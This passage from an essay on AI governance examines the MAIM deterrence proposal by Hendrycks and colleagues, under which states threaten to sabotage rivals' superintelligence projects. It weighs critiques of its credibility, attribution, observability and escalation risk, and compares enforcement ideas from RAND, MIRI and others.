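Sabotage could range from covertly degrading a training run to physically destroying a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to discuss in advance what would provoke each form of sabotage, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but under nuclear deterrence states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to attack before a rival's project succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

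They present the threat of sabotage as a way to get states to accept inspectors. States have little reason to open their data centres today, but they might prefer to if secrecy made a rival more likely to attack. Sabotage could then serve as the penalty for breaking an agreement.

### Attribution, credibility and escalation

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, three analysts at RAND, published an early critique, and Mazarr restates its main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat of attack is not credible. They also see no obvious moment to attack, and expect each side to watch the other with growing suspicion, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

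The threat might also fail to deter even if it were credible. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote the critique, a state that stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. Let V be the value of finishing, p the chance that sabotage succeeds, and D whatever the state would lose in an attack beyond the programme itself. Racing pays less than stopping only if

p × D > (1 − p) × V

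If sabotage inflicts no loss (D = 0), racing is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of success. To deter racing, D must exceed a quarter of the value of success (V) if sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, and all of V if it works half the time. An attack that only halted a training run would probably not inflict enough loss to deter racing, and a more damaging attack would be more likely to start a war.

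Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A determined state would have to spend money on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research. It might also choose safer methods if rivals tied their threats to the most dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is AI research that runs without people, because a state that achieved it could pull far ahead. David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, objects that such research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years, and argue that ambiguous limits can also deter. For example, the United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no state has taken the grid down.

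That answer does not help a government that cannot see what its rival is doing. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, describes two errors American officials might make. They might see China preparing a national cloud service, mistake it for a rush to superintelligence, and attack. Or they might miss a better algorithm that counting chips would not reveal, as DeepSeek's progress surprised them in January 2025. The proposed red line is especially hard to observe. Even with confidential evidence from inside Anthropic, which is more than a foreign intelligence agency would usually have, METR found several plausible readings of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

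Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues approaches the problem from the defender's side. It asks how a leading AI power can discourage attacks, and sorts the options into three groups:

| Approach | Examples | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and pre-empt | Hide, harden or duplicate facilities; strike an attacker's forces first | High costs up front; an attacker can choose the weakest point; a first strike could start a war |
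| Threaten and respond | Promise retaliation | The threat may be too costly to carry out, and a covert attacker may expect to escape blame |
| Reassure and reward | Openness, shared technology, deliberate vulnerability | Suspicion fades slowly, and benefits can end |

Attribution matters most for small attacks. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a saboteur might corrupt a training run without leaving proof. Retaliation in kind might not frighten a state that was losing the race, because it would have less to lose from an exchange of attacks on AI projects. Small attacks could also grow into a large war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need attribution, since a developer who fears sabotage has reason to hold back, whoever the saboteur might be. However, they also want early sabotage to serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. It cannot do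 so if the victim mistakes it for a software fault or blames another country.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for escalation risks that any race to superintelligence would create. They say poor intelligence could lead to a panicked attack with or without their framework, and agreed steps would at least give leaders options short of war. This is a reasonable defence of planning and communication, but a less convincing defence of the threat itself, because leaders who had publicly promised to act might find it harder to wait for better evidence.

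Mazarr would instead reduce the temptation to attack. Washington and Beijing would promise not to strike each other's AI projects, and the United States would improve its intelligence gathering, keep up in AI, and make its infrastructure and society more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also makes resilience central. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment that would justify a war. Resilience would be less reassuring if one state suddenly moved far ahead.

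Hendrycks and Khoja want data centres to stay vulnerable to attack, and warn that a rival could see heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. Mazarr instead recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure so that no attack could destroy it. That would make a first strike less attractive, but undeclared computing harder for inspectors to find. An agreement could allow fortified data centres and spare capacity while forbidding secret sites, though inspectors would then have a list of sites that a rival could target.

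### What each side expects enforcement to do

Arms control experts generally expect inspectors to supply evidence and governments to decide how to respond. In US-Soviet treaties, the ultimate remedy was to withdraw and rearm. The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 and withdrew in 2019, which freed it to build the same kind of missile. Withdrawal restores a balance if the danger is a rival's advantage. But those who think AI itself is the danger would find it a poor remedy, because a second country resuming dangerous training would add to the risk.

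Some AI safety researchers therefore want enforcement that stops the violator. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recalls that the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called in 2023 for states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike. His proposal and MAIM both assume that outsiders could recognise a dangerous project in time and that destroying it would prevent superintelligence. Yudkowsky wants states to use force to uphold an international ban, while Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states could threaten it before reaching any agreement.

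Others in AI governance are closer to the arms control view. Wasil thinks an agreement could be worthwhile even if it lasted only 10, 30 or 50 years, as long as researchers used the time to learn how to control advanced AI. Brundage wants an agency for the many risks that governments already agree on, and expects diplomacy to deal with the rest. Vaynman and Volpe would punish outsiders commercially, by denying them advanced military AI.

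All these remedies are weakest against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council. Iran had neither when it faced sanctions and bombing, while Russia, which has both, escaped an official investigation into its alleged use of chemical weapons.
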